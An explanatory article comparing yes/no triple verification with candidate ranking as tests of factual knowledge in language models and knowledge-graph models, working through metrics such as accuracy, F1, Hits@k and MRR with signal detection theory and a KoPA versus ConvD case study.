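# Yes/no fact checking versus ranking candidate answers: how the form of a test changes what a language model appears to know

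## Two ways to test whether a model knows a fact

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. It also picks up many of the facts in that text, and anyone who plans to rely on the model will want to know which ones. Researchers commonly test this in two ways. They can show the model a statement and ask whether it is true, or they can ask a question, offer several possible answers and see how high the model ranks the right one. The two tests often give different results for the same model, partly because of how the tests work.

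Much of the vocabulary for these tests comes from research on knowledge graphs, which is older than today's language models.

### Triples and knowledge graphs

The fact that Paris is the capital of France has three parts: a subject (Paris), a relation (capital of) and an object (France). Written as (Paris, capital of, France), it is called a *triple*. Longer sentences can be split into several triples. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Nickel, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) splits a sentence about the actor Leonard Nimoy, who played Spock in *Star Trek*, into five, including (Leonard Nimoy, played, Spock) and (Spock, character in, Star Trek). Triples that share a name form a network, and a large collection of them is a *knowledge graph*. The things it names, called entities, may be people, cities, films, genes or drugs. Wikidata, which volunteers maintain, is a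 well-known example. Another is Freebase, the source of several standard test sets. According to Nickel and colleagues, it contained 637 million facts about 40 million entities.

Even the largest knowledge graphs lack some triples, and researchers first used both tests to see whether a program could supply or check them. Many of the earlier programs were embedding models, which represent each entity as a list of numbers and compute a score for any triple. Researchers now give language models the same tests, usually as written prompts.

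### One fact as two prompts

*Triple verification*, which the literature also calls triple classification, presents one complete triple and asks whether it is true. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Completion*, use the wording "Is this true: Steve Jobs founded Apple Inc.?", and the reply they hope for is "Yes, this is true." For the fact about Paris the prompt becomes:

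> Is this true: Paris is the capital of France?

A test also needs statements whose correct answer is no. Researchers usually make them by replacing one part of a true triple, as in "Is this true: Lyon is the capital of France?" A *negative* is a triple labeled false in the test.

*Candidate ranking* takes one part of the triple out, which leaves (?, capital of, France), and asks which of several candidates belongs in the gap. Over a knowledge graph the same task goes by the name of link prediction. The answers on offer are the *candidate set*. *KICGPT* (2024) gives ChatGPT a question and a list of candidates, and instructs it to sort the list by likelihood, keeping every candidate and adding none. A shortened prompt of that kind, with six cities that *KG-CF* (2025) uses as a sample candidate set, would read:

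> The candidate answers are [Tokyo, Berlin, Paris, London, Kyoto, Peking]. Which city is the capital of France? Sort the list from the most likely answer to the least likely. Keep every candidate and add no new ones.

The score depends on where Paris lands in the sorted list.

These prompts reveal different amounts about the answer. A verification prompt states the whole answer, so the model only has to recognise it, and random guessing gets half the statements right. A ranking prompt lists the right answer without marking it. With the six cities above, the list is a large hint because only Paris is in France, so a model could rank it first without having learned which French city is the capital. The example prompt in *KICGPT* gives an even larger hint. It asks what type of union Stan Laurel's marriage was, and seven of the ten candidates, including HBO and the Crusades, are not types of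 union.

*Generation* shows the model neither the answer nor a list of options. The prompt is just "The capital of France is", and the model has to complete it. This makes scoring harder, because somebody must decide which replies count as correct. Yao and colleagues accept a reply if it contains the words of the right answer, so a rambling reply that names several cities could pass.

Both verification and ranking can use a score instead of the model's written reply. Embedding models give every triple a score, and a language model can supply one too, such as the probability it gives to the word "yes". Verification compares the score with a fixed cut-off, the *threshold*, and the answer is yes if the score reaches it. In an early example, *Reasoning With Neural Tensor Networks for Knowledge Base Completion* (2013), Socher, Chen and colleagues tested embedding models this way on questions such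 as "Does a dog have a tail?" They chose a separate threshold for each relation, using a development set separate from the test triples.

Ranking needs no threshold. Leaving ties aside, the rank of Paris is 1 plus the number of candidates with a higher score, so it depends only on how Paris's score compares with those of the other candidates. If a model's scores are all far too high, every candidate will pass the threshold for a yes in the yes/no test, but the ranking may still be perfect.

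### Scoring five questions

Suppose a model takes both tests on five capitals. It receives one statement per country in the verification test and sorts ten cities per country in the ranking test.

| Country | Statement shown | Truth | Model's answer | Rank of the right capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris is the capital | true | yes | 1 |
| Australia | Canberra is the capital | true | yes | 1 |
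| Turkey | Ankara is the capital | true | no | 2 |
| Canada | Toronto is the capital | false | yes | 2 |
| Myanmar | Bangkok is the capital | false | no | 5 |

*Accuracy* is the share of statements the model judges correctly. The model is right about France, Australia and Myanmar, so its accuracy is 3/5, or 60%.

*F1* looks only at how well the model's yes answers match the true statements. It combines precision, the share of yes answers that are right, with recall, the share of true statements that get a yes. Here the model says yes three times and is right twice, so precision is 2/3. Two of the three true statements get a yes, so recall is also 2/3. The formula is

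F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to 0.67. A program that said yes to all five statements would match the model's accuracy of 60% and beat it on F1, with 0.75, without knowing a single capital.

*Hits@k* is the share of questions for which the right answer is among the top k candidates. Hits@1 is 2/5, or 40%, and Hits@3 is 4/5, or 80%. *Mean reciprocal rank* (MRR) averages 1 divided by the rank:

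MRR = (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/5) / 5 = 0.64.

So one model scored 60%, 0.67, 40%, 80% and 0.64 on the same five countries, and none of these is the share of capitals it knows. One reason is clear from the Myanmar row, where the model gets full credit for rejecting Bangkok even though it ranks the real capital, Naypyidaw, only fifth. How often that happens depends on which false statements the tester picks.

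The ranking measure can also change which model scores higher. MRR rewards first place heavily. Moving an answer from second to first adds 0.5 to its score, while moving it from tenth to fifth adds 0.1. *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Moon, Kang and Ko, 2026) compares a model that ranks three right answers 1st, 2nd and 50th with one that ranks them 2nd, 2nd and 5th. The first model wins on MRR, 0.51 to 0.40. The second wins on Hits@5 because it places all three answers in the top five, while the first places only two there. Which model is better depends on whether the user will read only the top answer or look through a shortlist.

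A multiple-choice question can be read as a short ranking test in which only first place counts, so accuracy on such questions is the same as Hits@1. Yao and colleagues run such a test when they ask how Steve Jobs and Apple Inc. are related and give a list of relations to choose from. The choice of options matters a good deal. If Istanbul was the answer ranked above Ankara in the toy test, a four-option question that left out Istanbul would turn the model's miss into a hit.

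### When a question has several right answers

Many questions have more than one true answer. Marie Curie, for example, was a citizen of Poland, Russia and France at different times. Suppose the test triple is (Marie Curie, citizen of, Poland), and the model, asked for her citizenship, ranks France first and Poland second. Its reciprocal rank is 1/2 instead of 1, even though both answers are true.

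*Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, by Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, proposed a remedy in 2013 that became standard practice. The test hides the subject of a triple, tries every entity in the dataset in its place, sorts the results by score and notes the rank of the right one. It then does the same for the object. In the *filtered setting*, the researchers remove every other candidate that would also make a triple recorded anywhere in the dataset before they note the rank. In the raw setting, they leave those candidates in. If the dataset records that Curie was a French citizen, filtering removes France from the list and Poland moves up to first.

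On FB15k, a dataset with 14,951 entities from Freebase, the TransE model that Bordes and colleagues introduced ranked the right answer in the top ten 34.9% of the time in the raw setting. The same model did so 47.1% of the time in the filtered setting.

### Why a missing triple may still be true

The filter can remove only true answers that have been recorded. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) uses a small sample graph that lists only Polish citizenship for Curie. With that graph, the filter leaves France in the candidate list, and the model loses half its credit for a correct answer.

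A knowledge graph is a list of things that are true. Most have no way of stating that something is false, and there are too many falsehoods to list. Nickel and colleagues calculated that the entities and relations in Freebase can form more than 10¹⁹ triples, nearly all of them false. False triples are therefore absent from the graph, but so are many true ones. For example, Freebase lacked a place of birth for 71% of the people in it.

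The *closed-world assumption* treats any triple missing from the graph as false, while the *open-world assumption* allows that it may be true or false. *BLADE* (2026) gives each triple two labels, *y* for whether it is true and *o* for whether the graph records it. Under the open-world assumption, *o* = 0 does not imply *y* = 0. This assumption is clearly more accurate for a graph like Freebase, but a tester cannot work under it because, as Razniewski and colleagues point out, it never permits the answer "no". If asked whether Curie was an Australian citizen, someone applying it strictly to the graph can only answer "unknown".

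Verification needs statements whose right answer is no, so testers use the closed-world assumption and treat triples missing from the graph as false. Socher and colleagues built a test in which half the triples were true and half were altered, such as (Pablo Picasso, nationality, Spain) changed to (Pablo Picasso, nationality, United States). Applied to the sample graph, the same procedure could change Curie's citizenship from Polish to French, which she also held, and the test would then mark a model wrong for saying yes. This should be rare with random swaps, because so few of the possible triples are true. More plausible swaps make the test harder, but they also make this error more likely. People can check the negatives by hand, as Cao, Ji and colleagues (2021) did in *Are Missing Links Predictable?* for a dataset that also has a third label, "unknown".

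Ranking still penalizes a model for every unrecorded truth it places above the recorded answer, though it looks safer because nobody has to declare any particular statement false. Moon and colleagues give the open-world assumption as the reason the field adopted ranking measures, which only require the recorded answer to come near the top. In one of their examples, an embedding model had to name a place in Quebec, and the recorded answer was the town of Rosemère. The model ranked it 146th. Filtering out 137 other recorded places moved it up to 9th. Seven of the eight places still above it are in Quebec but were missing from the graph, and without them Rosemère comes 2nd. Its reciprocal rank rises from 0.007 to 0.11 to 0.5 over these three steps.

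*Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption* (Yang, Lin and Zhang, 2022) describes a similar case, a question about the sports at the 1956 Summer Olympics. The test listed two answers, swimming and sailing, and the model ranked both fifth, for an MRR of 20%. All four sports ranked above them, including boxing and water polo, had also been part of the Games. Adding the missing sports to the answer list raised the MRR on the question to 82%.

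Both cases were chosen to illustrate the problem, and the average effect may be much smaller. Shirvani-Mahdavi, Akrami and Li (2025), in *On Large-Scale Evaluation of Embedding Models for Knowledge Graph Completion*, trained four models on a random tenth of a large Freebase dataset and computed their scores twice, filtering first with that tenth and then with the full data. Filtering with the full data raised MRR by 3.94% to 6.98% of its original value, for instance from 0.68 to 0.72. The full data is also incomplete, so these figures probably understate the problem.

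The errors do not always cancel out when researchers compare models. A stronger model ranks more of the unrecorded true answers highly, and each one can lower the rank of a recorded answer. Yang and colleagues calculate that on a graph with many gaps, even a perfect model would have an MRR well below 1. They also calculate that as models improve, further improvements raise the MRR less and less, until the weaker of two models can score higher by chance.

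### Which test suits which job

The people who build knowledge graphs use both tests, at different stages. *TRIAGE* (TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer, 2026) places verification at the point where a program has just proposed a new triple and somebody must decide whether to add it to the graph. Nickel and colleagues give the example of software that reads the web and extracts the claim that Barack Obama was born in Kenya. The graph's maintainer needs a yes or no about that claim, not a list of other possible birthplaces. Ranking comes later, when the graph is missing a fact and the maintainer wants to know what it should be.

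A good result on either ranking or verification is weak evidence about the other. Ranking always puts some candidate first, even when none is correct. A model ranking possible spouses for someone who never married will still put a name at the top. For this reason, *BLADE* scores the order of the candidates separately from the probability that a given triple is true. Verification can reject a wrong name, but when a real answer is missing, rejecting one wrong candidate does little to find it.

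## The same knowledge, different scores: a worked calculation

Part of the gap between the two tests is arithmetic. Suppose a model gives every triple a score, and a tester uses the same scores for both tests. The model's knowledge doesn't change, so any difference in the results must come from the tests.

Most of the mathematics comes from *signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed decades ago to study how well people detect faint sounds and lights. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), a standard guide to the formulas, describes a yes/no task in which a listener hears either a tone or nothing and says whether there was a tone. It also describes a forced-choice task, in which each trial contains one signal and at least one distractor, and the person must pick the signal. The yes/no task corresponds to triple verification, and the forced-choice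 task corresponds to candidate ranking when only first place counts.

### The imaginary model

Suppose the scores of false triples follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of true triples follow the same curve shifted up by d'. This shift, measured in standard deviations, is the model's *sensitivity*. When d' is 0, the two curves coincide and the scores give no information about which triples are true.

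The model in this example has d' = 3, a wide separation. Only about one false triple in 740 scores higher than the average true one.

The formulas below use Φ(z), the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its average. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1.5) = 0.933.

### One triple, then two

In the yes/no test, the model says yes when a score exceeds the threshold t. It accepts a true triple with probability Φ(d' − t), the *hit rate*, and rejects a false one with probability Φ(t). If half the triples in the test are true,

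accuracy = ½ [Φ(d' − t) + Φ(t)].

Landy explains in the handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* that the best threshold for such a balanced test lies where the two curves cross. That point is halfway between the averages, at d'/2. Both terms then equal Φ(d'/2), so the accuracy is also Φ(d'/2). With d' = 3, it is Φ(1.5), or 93.3%.

Now give the model one true and one false triple together and let it pick the one with the higher score. The difference between the two scores has an average of d' and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of independent scores add up. The model therefore picks correctly with probability

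AUC = Φ(d'/√2),

which is 98.3% here. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true triple scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. The abbreviation stands for "area under the curve", the curve in question being a plot of the hit rate against the rate of wrong yes answers at every possible threshold.

So the error rate falls from 6.7% to 1.7% without any gain in knowledge. A true triple with an unusually low score, say 1.2, fails the yes/no test with a threshold of 1.5. In a pair, it still ranks first if the false triple scores lower, which happens 88% of the time.

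### Adding more candidates

Each new candidate is another chance for a false answer to score higher than the right one. Suppose the right answer has a score of x. One negative scores lower with probability Φ(x), and all N − 1 negatives do so with probability Φ(x)^(N−1), provided their scores are independent. The last step is to average over all the scores the right answer might have, weighting each by how often it occurs:

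P(first place) = ∫ φ(x − d') Φ(x)^(N−1) dx,

where φ is the height of the normal curve and the integral runs over all possible scores. This is the formula behind a widely used table by Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, which covers up to 1,000 alternatives. A computer has to work out the integral numerically.

The expected rank is simpler. Each of the N − 1 negatives scores higher than the right answer with probability 1 − AUC, so

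expected rank = 1 + (N − 1)(1 − AUC).

*Rethinking Sampling Strategy in Link Prediction* (2026) uses nearly the same relation in reverse to estimate AUC, dividing the average rank by the number of candidates and subtracting the result from 1.

Here is the model with d' = 3 on candidate sets of different sizes:

| Candidates | First place by guessing | First place with d' = 3 | Expected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
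| 2 | 50% | 98% | 1.02 |
| 4 | 25% | 96% | 1.05 |
| 10 | 10% | 90% | 1.15 |
| 100 | 1% | 68% | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 41% | 18 |
| 14,541 | 0.007% | 18% | 247 |

The last row has as many candidates as there are entities in FB15k-237, a common test set. In *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference*, Toutanova and Chen derived it from the older FB15k by removing relations that nearly duplicated or reversed others. They ranked all the entities in the filtered setting, but this calculation ignores the filter.

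A model with a yes/no accuracy of 93% can thus fail to rank the right answer first on more than four questions in five. This can happen because the right answer has to outscore every other candidate. A right answer that scores higher than 99.9% of all negatives has a 91% chance of coming first among 100 candidates (0.999⁹⁹), but among 14,541 candidates, about 15 negatives will typically score above it.

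The same reasoning works without bell curves. For each question, let U be the share of negatives that score below the right answer. AUC is the average of U across questions, and the chance of first place among N candidates is the average of U^(N−1). *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* (2017) proves a general result of this kind and uses it to predict how a classifier's accuracy will fall as the number of possible answers grows. With thousands of candidates, only questions where U is extremely close to 1 add much to the chance of first place.

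Some researchers rank the right answer against a small random sample of entities to save computing time. *Model Graph Inductive Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026), for instance, uses 50 random negatives. The imaginary model would have a Hits@10 of about 98% on such a test and 42% against all 14,541 entities.

In *Are We Wasting Time?*, Cornell, Karlgren and colleagues (2024) measured this effect for six real models on FB15k-237. When they sampled 10% of the entities, their estimates of MRR were off by 0.21 to 0.23 on average. They attribute the overestimate to the many easy negatives in a random sample. In the imaginary model all negatives are equally hard, but its MRR still rises from 0.26 to 0.48 with a 10% sample, so a gap of that size can arise just because there are fewer rivals.

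### Why the average rank is 247 and the median is 21

With 14,541 candidates, half of the right answers land at about rank 21 or better, although the average rank is 247. The reason is that equal steps in score produce very unequal steps in rank:

| Score of the right answer | Expected rank among 14,541 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 2 | 332 |
| 1 | 2,308 |

A right answer with the average score of 3 would rise at most 20 places if it scored higher, but it would fall about 311 places if it scored one standard deviation lower, at 2. Roughly 16% of right answers score below 2, and they account for more than four fifths of the average rank. On about 81% of questions, the right answer ranks better than this average.

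The average rank therefore depends mostly on the questions the model handles worst, while Hits@1 and MRR depend mostly on those it handles best. *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction* (2020) cautions that a model can have an excellent Hits@k without a good average rank.

### Asking yes or no about every candidate

A tester could also run the yes/no test on all 14,541 candidates for one question, asking whether each entity is the capital of France. The threshold stays at 1.5, where the model had 93.3% accuracy on the balanced test.

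At that threshold it wrongly accepts 6.68% of false triples. Out of 14,540 that is about 970 false capitals. It also accepts Paris with a probability of 93.3%. The precision of its yes answers is therefore roughly

0.933 / (0.933 + 971) ≈ 0.001,

or 0.1%. On the balanced test it was 93.3%. The model and its threshold have not changed, only the *base rate*, the share of tested triples that are true. It fell from one in two to one in 14,541.

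Accuracy does not reveal the problem, because the model still classifies 93.3% of the individual triples correctly. A program that rejected every candidate would classify 99.99% of them correctly.

A higher threshold reduces the false acceptances but costs true ones. Landy gives the threshold that makes the fewest errors for any base rate:

best threshold = d'/2 + ln(false triples / true triples) / d'.

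With 14,540 false triples for each true one, this comes to about 4.7. The model then accepts a false candidate on only about one question in 50, but it rejects the right answer about 95% of the time. *Attribute-Enhanced Similarity Ranking for Sparse Link Prediction* (2024) similarly finds that in an artificial network where links are rare, the most accurate yes/no method predicts no links at all.

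AUC does not reveal the problem either, because it does not depend on the share of true triples. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) compared prediction methods for ordinary networks, such as networks of contacts between people, on balanced tests and on tests with a 1:10 imbalance. In many of the imbalanced cases, ranking the methods by AUC gave a considerably different order from ranking them by a measure based on precision. The paper warns that conclusions from balanced tests may therefore be wrong.

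Ranking makes better use of the same scores here. About 970 false capitals score above the threshold, but only about 20 score above an average right answer. Somebody looking for the missing capital could reasonably check 21 names, but not 970.

### Moving the threshold

So far the yes/no test has made the model look better than the ranking test did, but the opposite can happen too. If we lower the threshold in the balanced test from 1.5 to 0, the model accepts 99.9% of true triples but also half of the false ones, and its accuracy falls to 75%. A threshold of 3 also gives 75%, because the model then rejects half of the true triples.

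Ranking uses no threshold, so the right answer still comes first among 100 candidates 68% of the time. A tester who saw only the 75% would greatly underestimate the model's knowledge.

Signal detection theory was designed to separate these two influences. *Sensitivity* is how far apart the true and false scores lie, and *response bias* is a tendency to favor yes or no whatever the content. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of jury instructions on the meaning of reasonable doubt, which change how willing jurors are to convict but not how well they can tell guilty defendants from innocent ones.

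To separate the two, a tester needs the hit rate and the *false-alarm rate*, which is the share of false triples that get a yes. If z is the inverse of Φ, so that it turns a share back into a number of standard deviations, then

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

At the threshold of 1.5, the rates are 93.3% and 6.7%, and d' = 1.5 − (−1.5) = 3. At the threshold of 0, they are 99.87% and 50%, and d' = 3 − 0 = 3. Accuracy changed by 18 points, but sensitivity stayed the same. Overall accuracy combines the two rates, so readers can't do this calculation if a paper reports only accuracy.

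Language models do lean towards one answer or the other on some yes/no questions, but a badly placed threshold cannot explain every poor result. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, points out that a bias shifts the answers to all items alike, so it cannot push sensitivity below zero. Negative sensitivity means that the scores themselves are in the wrong order. In Laubrock's pilot work, the small model GPT-5.4-mini judged whether people or AI had written a set of German chat messages. The AUC of its confidence ratings was between 0.20 and 0.34, where guessing would give 0.5, so changing the threshold could not have fixed its answers.

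### Correcting for guessing

Raw scores from the two tests are hard to compare partly because guessing earns 50% on one and almost nothing on the other. A common correction rescales the score so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 1:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance).

Suppose one model gets 75% on a balanced yes/no test and another gets 70% on questions with four options. Corrected for guessing, their scores are (0.75 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.50 and (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60, so the model with the lower raw score did better. Its sensitivity is also higher. Hacker and Ratcliff's table gives a d' of 1.49 for 70% with four options, while 75% on the yes/no test at the best threshold implies a d' of 1.35.

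The correction removes the credit for lucky guesses, but it does not make the tests equally difficult. With d' fixed at 3, the imaginary model has a corrected score of 0.87 on the yes/no test. Its corrected score for ranking the right answer first is 0.94 with four candidates, 0.67 with 100 and 0.18 with 14,541.

Average rank needs a version of its own. A guesser's expected rank is (N + 1)/2, as *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* (2022) derives, or 7,271 on FB15k-237. *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation* proposes an adjusted index that is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking:

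adjusted index = 1 − (average rank − 1) / (expected rank by guessing − 1).

The index is 0.966 for the imaginary model, whether there are 100 candidates or 14,541. In this example it equals the chance-corrected AUC, 2 × AUC − 1. It allows comparison between datasets of different sizes, but it doesn't show that the correct answer ranks first 68% of the time with 100 candidates and only 18% with 14,541.

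That kind of concealment can mislead a whole field. In *Link prediction using low-dimensional node embeddings*, Menand and Seshadhri (2024) argue that a popular family of methods for predicting links in networks has a good reputation because researchers evaluated it with AUC. When Menand and Seshadhri scored the predictions separately for each node, the methods failed.

### Where real models differ

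The calculation assumes that all negatives are equally hard, but in a real knowledge graph they are not. Cornell and colleagues found that a simple rule could dismiss 58.4% of the candidates on FB15k-237 without using the question's other entity, because entities of that kind hardly ever occur with the relation. Other negatives are hard because they are plausible answers of the right type. Suppose 100 of the 14,540 negatives are hard, with scores averaging 2 instead of 0. Yes/no accuracy with randomly chosen negatives hardly moves, from 93.3% to 93.1%, because a random negative is almost never one of these 100. The expected rank rises only from 247 to about 270, but the chance of first place drops from 18% to about 8%.

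Scores for the same question are also unlikely to be independent. A model might give high scores to every statement about a famous person and low scores to every statement about an obscure one. Suppose each question shifts the scores of all its candidates up or down together, by an amount with a standard deviation of 1. The ranking doesn't change, because the candidates keep their order. But the yes/no test applies one threshold to every question, so its best possible accuracy falls from 93% to 86%. Setting a separate threshold for each relation, as Socher and colleagues did, can remove only the part of the shift that all questions about a relation share.

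The two bell curves may also differ in width. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three small open models on factual questions, using the probability a model gave to its own answer as the score. In all 42 test conditions, the results pointed to a wider spread of scores for correct answers than for incorrect ones. In one condition with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the fitted spread for incorrect answers was 0.63 times the spread for correct ones.

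If the scores of the imaginary model's true triples have a spread 1/0.63 times as wide, and their average is raised to 3.98 to keep AUC at 98.3%, the expected rank remains 247. The best yes/no accuracy with a single threshold is 94%, about the same as before. Yet the right answer now comes first among 14,541 candidates about half the time instead of 18% of the time, because the wider curve puts many more right answers at the very top. The tester could not have detected this change from yes/no accuracy or AUC. With unequal spreads, the simple formula for d' also gives different values at different thresholds, so it no longer separates sensitivity cleanly from bias.

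A real model may not have a single d' for every test. Cacioli also gave the models questions with four options, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 97.5% correctly, which corresponds to a d' of 3.31. When the task was to separate the model's own correct answers from its mistakes by their probabilities, d' was only 1.39, using a version that allows for unequal spreads. Some of the gap is due to the scoring program, which marked many correct answers wrong. Another likely reason is that the model produced the mistakes itself, and these are harder to tell from the truth than wrong options somebody else selected.

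The wording of the task can also affect the score. Laubrock trained simple classifiers on the internal states of several language models and found that they could separate true from false statements almost perfectly, including statements with a negation. The answers of several base models, which lack the extra training that turns a model into an assistant, reflected little of that information. A d' calculated from a model's answers measures only the information reflected in them, and the model may contain more.

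## A fine-tuned language model tested both ways on knowledge graphs

From 2023 onwards, researchers reported that language models could learn to check triples very well, and later that the models were poor at completing them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues wrote in *Filter-then-Generate* that language models consistently did worse than conventional methods at filling gaps in knowledge graphs, even after careful prompting or special training. The most direct evidence for this contrast concerns a model called KoPA, which its makers tested with yes/no questions and another team later tested with ranking. The results are far apart, but the two tests differed in much more than their form.

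### Training a model to answer true or false

Yao and colleagues built an early system of this kind, KG-LLM, by *fine-tuning* open language models, or training them further on examples of a particular task. They turned triples into questions paired with the desired replies and trained several models on them, including versions of LLaMA, Meta's family of open models. For verification, they used two datasets from Socher and colleagues in which the false triples are altered versions of true ones. WN11 comes from WordNet, a dictionary that links English words by meaning, and FB13 comes from Freebase. The best version, KG-LLaMA2-13B, correctly judged 96.6% of the WN11 triples and 90.7% of the FB13 triples. Yao and colleagues do not describe how they made the false triples for training.

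Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-7B scored only 21.1% on WN11 and 9.1% on FB13. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so ignorance can't explain such low results. The scoring program marked a reply correct only if it contained a suitable word, such as "yes" for a true statement or "no" for a false one, and LLaMA-7B evidently often wrote neither. Asked whether Everett T. Moore was a librarian, it replied, "I was wondering if anyone could tell me if this is true." Fine-tuning raised its FB13 score to 89.2%, but part of that gain came from learning to answer the question at all. When people read the replies, GPT-4, which had no such training, got 94 of 100 FB13 questions right, the same score as KG-LLaMA-13B.

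The same models did much worse when they had to supply a missing entity. KG-LLaMA2-13B named the correct entity 26.8% of the time on WN18RR, another WordNet dataset, and 9.5% of the time on YAGO3-10, a large general knowledge graph. These scores rose to 31.5% and 13.3% when the prompt also listed five neighbors of the known entity. Yao and colleagues call the measure Hits@1, but the models had to generate their answers because the prompt offered no candidates.

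On YAGO3-10, KG-LLaMA-7B got 70.3% of the multiple-choice questions about relations right, but only 7.8% of the questions about missing entities. The dataset has 37 relations and 123,182 entities. Both are completion tasks and neither is a yes/no test, so the large gap suggests that the model's score depends heavily on how many answers are possible and whether it can see them.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Making Large Language Models Perform Better in Knowledge Graph Completion*, pointed out that a prompt containing a single triple leaves out everything else the graph records about its entities. Their method, KoPA (Knowledge Prefix Adapter), was meant to give the model more of this information. They first trained an embedding model, RotatE, to represent each entity and relation as a list of 512 numbers. An adapter then converted the lists for the subject, relation and object into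 three "virtual tokens", in the format a language model uses internally for pieces of words. They put these tokens before the written prompt and fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions, to answer true or false.

They tested it on three datasets, with one false triple for every true one:

| Dataset | Source | True / false test triples | Fine-tuned on text only | KoPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
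| UMLS | medical concepts | 661 / 661 | 86.9% | 92.6% |
| CoDEx-S | Wikidata | 1,828 / 1,828 | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| FB15K-237N | Freebase | 8,226 / 8,226 | 73.5% | 77.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the fine-tuning. On CoDEx-S, Alpaca-7B scored 50.6% without it, because it answered yes to nearly everything. Ordinary fine-tuning on text raised its accuracy to 81.2%, and the graph embeddings added only about 1.6 points. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the embeddings with random numbers, accuracy was still 81.5%.

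KoPA also kept some of Alpaca's tendency to say yes. On FB15K-237N it accepted 94% of the true triples, and its precision of 70.8% implies that it accepted about 39% of the false ones. These two rates correspond to a sensitivity of about 1.85 under the formula from signal detection theory. A model with this sensitivity and a better-placed threshold would reach about 82% accuracy instead of 77.7%.

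### KoPA against ConvD

Zhang and colleagues never tested KoPA on ranking. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) did, in a version of *ConvD* accepted for publication in June 2025. The paper introduces ConvD, an embedding model whose version for FB15k-237 has 2.65 million adjustable numbers, compared with about 7 billion in Alpaca-7B.

Guo and colleagues note that KoPA reached accuracies above 70%. They call the yes/no task "considerably simplified", because the model only has to decide whether one candidate fits and never has to place it among others. They therefore turned the task into ranking, with these results:

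| Model | FB15k-237 MRR | FB15k-237 Hits@1 | WN18RR MRR | WN18RR Hits@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KoPA | 0.243 | 0.207 | 0.277 | 0.238 |
| ConvD | 0.409 | 0.320 | 0.479 | 0.465 |

Averaged over the two measures, KoPA scored 62% as high as ConvD on FB15k-237 and 55% as high on WN18RR. Guo and colleagues conclude that language models are well behind specialized models at pure ranking. They suggest this is because language models match learned patterns and do not follow the fixed logical structure of a graph, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

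### Why the drop is hard to interpret

KoPA's accuracy of about 78% and its ranking score of about 21% come from different datasets, so the gap can't be attributed to the form of the question alone. The yes/no dataset FB15K-237N has 13,104 entities and 93 relations, while the closely related ranking dataset FB15k-237 has 14,541 entities and 237 relations. WN18RR, also used for ranking, has no counterpart among KoPA's three yes/no datasets.

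KoPA needs an embedding for every entity, but the original paper has none for WordNet. Guo and colleagues must have either trained new embeddings or left them out, and they do not say which.

The ranking prompt has a similar gap. KoPA's three virtual tokens stand for the subject, the relation and the object, but a ranking question leaves out the object, so the third token had to be replaced or omitted. Zhang and colleagues had also trained KoPA only to answer true or false, so sorting a list was a new task. If Guo and colleagues used it without further training, they were partly measuring how well it followed unfamiliar instructions.

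In their one-sentence description of the prompt, Guo and colleagues say they asked the model to rank candidates and supplied "most of the relevant entities". They don't report how many candidates they supplied, who or what selected them, or whether the right answer was always on the list. ConvD scored every entity in the dataset. If KoPA's list was short and always contained the answer, KoPA scored lower than ConvD despite having an easier task. If the answer was often missing, KoPA could not have scored well no matter how many facts it had learned.

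Guo and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome. They searched systematically for ConvD's best settings and averaged its results over ten runs, but they report no comparable effort for KoPA. ConvD's Hits@1 on WN18RR also varies within the paper, from 0.465 in the comparison with KoPA to 0.447 in a table that tests ConvD's components. This difference doesn't change which model won, but a comparison by a neutral team would be more convincing.

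Accuracy would have dropped sharply even if the two tests had been perfectly matched. The imaginary model in the worked calculation, given KoPA's sensitivity of 1.85, would rank the right answer first among 14,541 candidates only about 2% of the time. KoPA's reported 20.7% is about ten times that, but its list was probably much shorter and the negatives in its yes/no test may have been harder than average, so the difference doesn't show that KoPA ranks surprisingly well. Still, a fall from 78% to 21% is not by itself evidence that a model loses access to its knowledge when it has to rank.

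The re-test indicates that KoPA's high accuracy on balanced true/false questions (77.7%) did not make it useful for finding missing entities in a graph, at least with the prompt that Guo and colleagues used.

The broader conclusion about language models is much weaker, and some of the evidence against it is in the same paper. KGT5 is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and writes its answer out as text. It beat ConvD on WN18RR, with an MRR of 0.508 to 0.479, but did far worse on FB15k-237. KICGPT, which combines ChatGPT with a conventional retriever, had already reached an MRR of 0.412 on FB15k-237, slightly above ConvD's 0.409.

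### One method on the same datasets

A better comparison would give one model both tests on the same triples. Such studies are hard to find, partly because some researchers use the task names loosely. *Ontology-Enhanced Knowledge Graph Completion using Large Language Models* (2025) reports its triple classification scores under the heading "Link Prediction Results", and Guo and colleagues likewise describe KoPA's accuracy as a way of evaluating link prediction.

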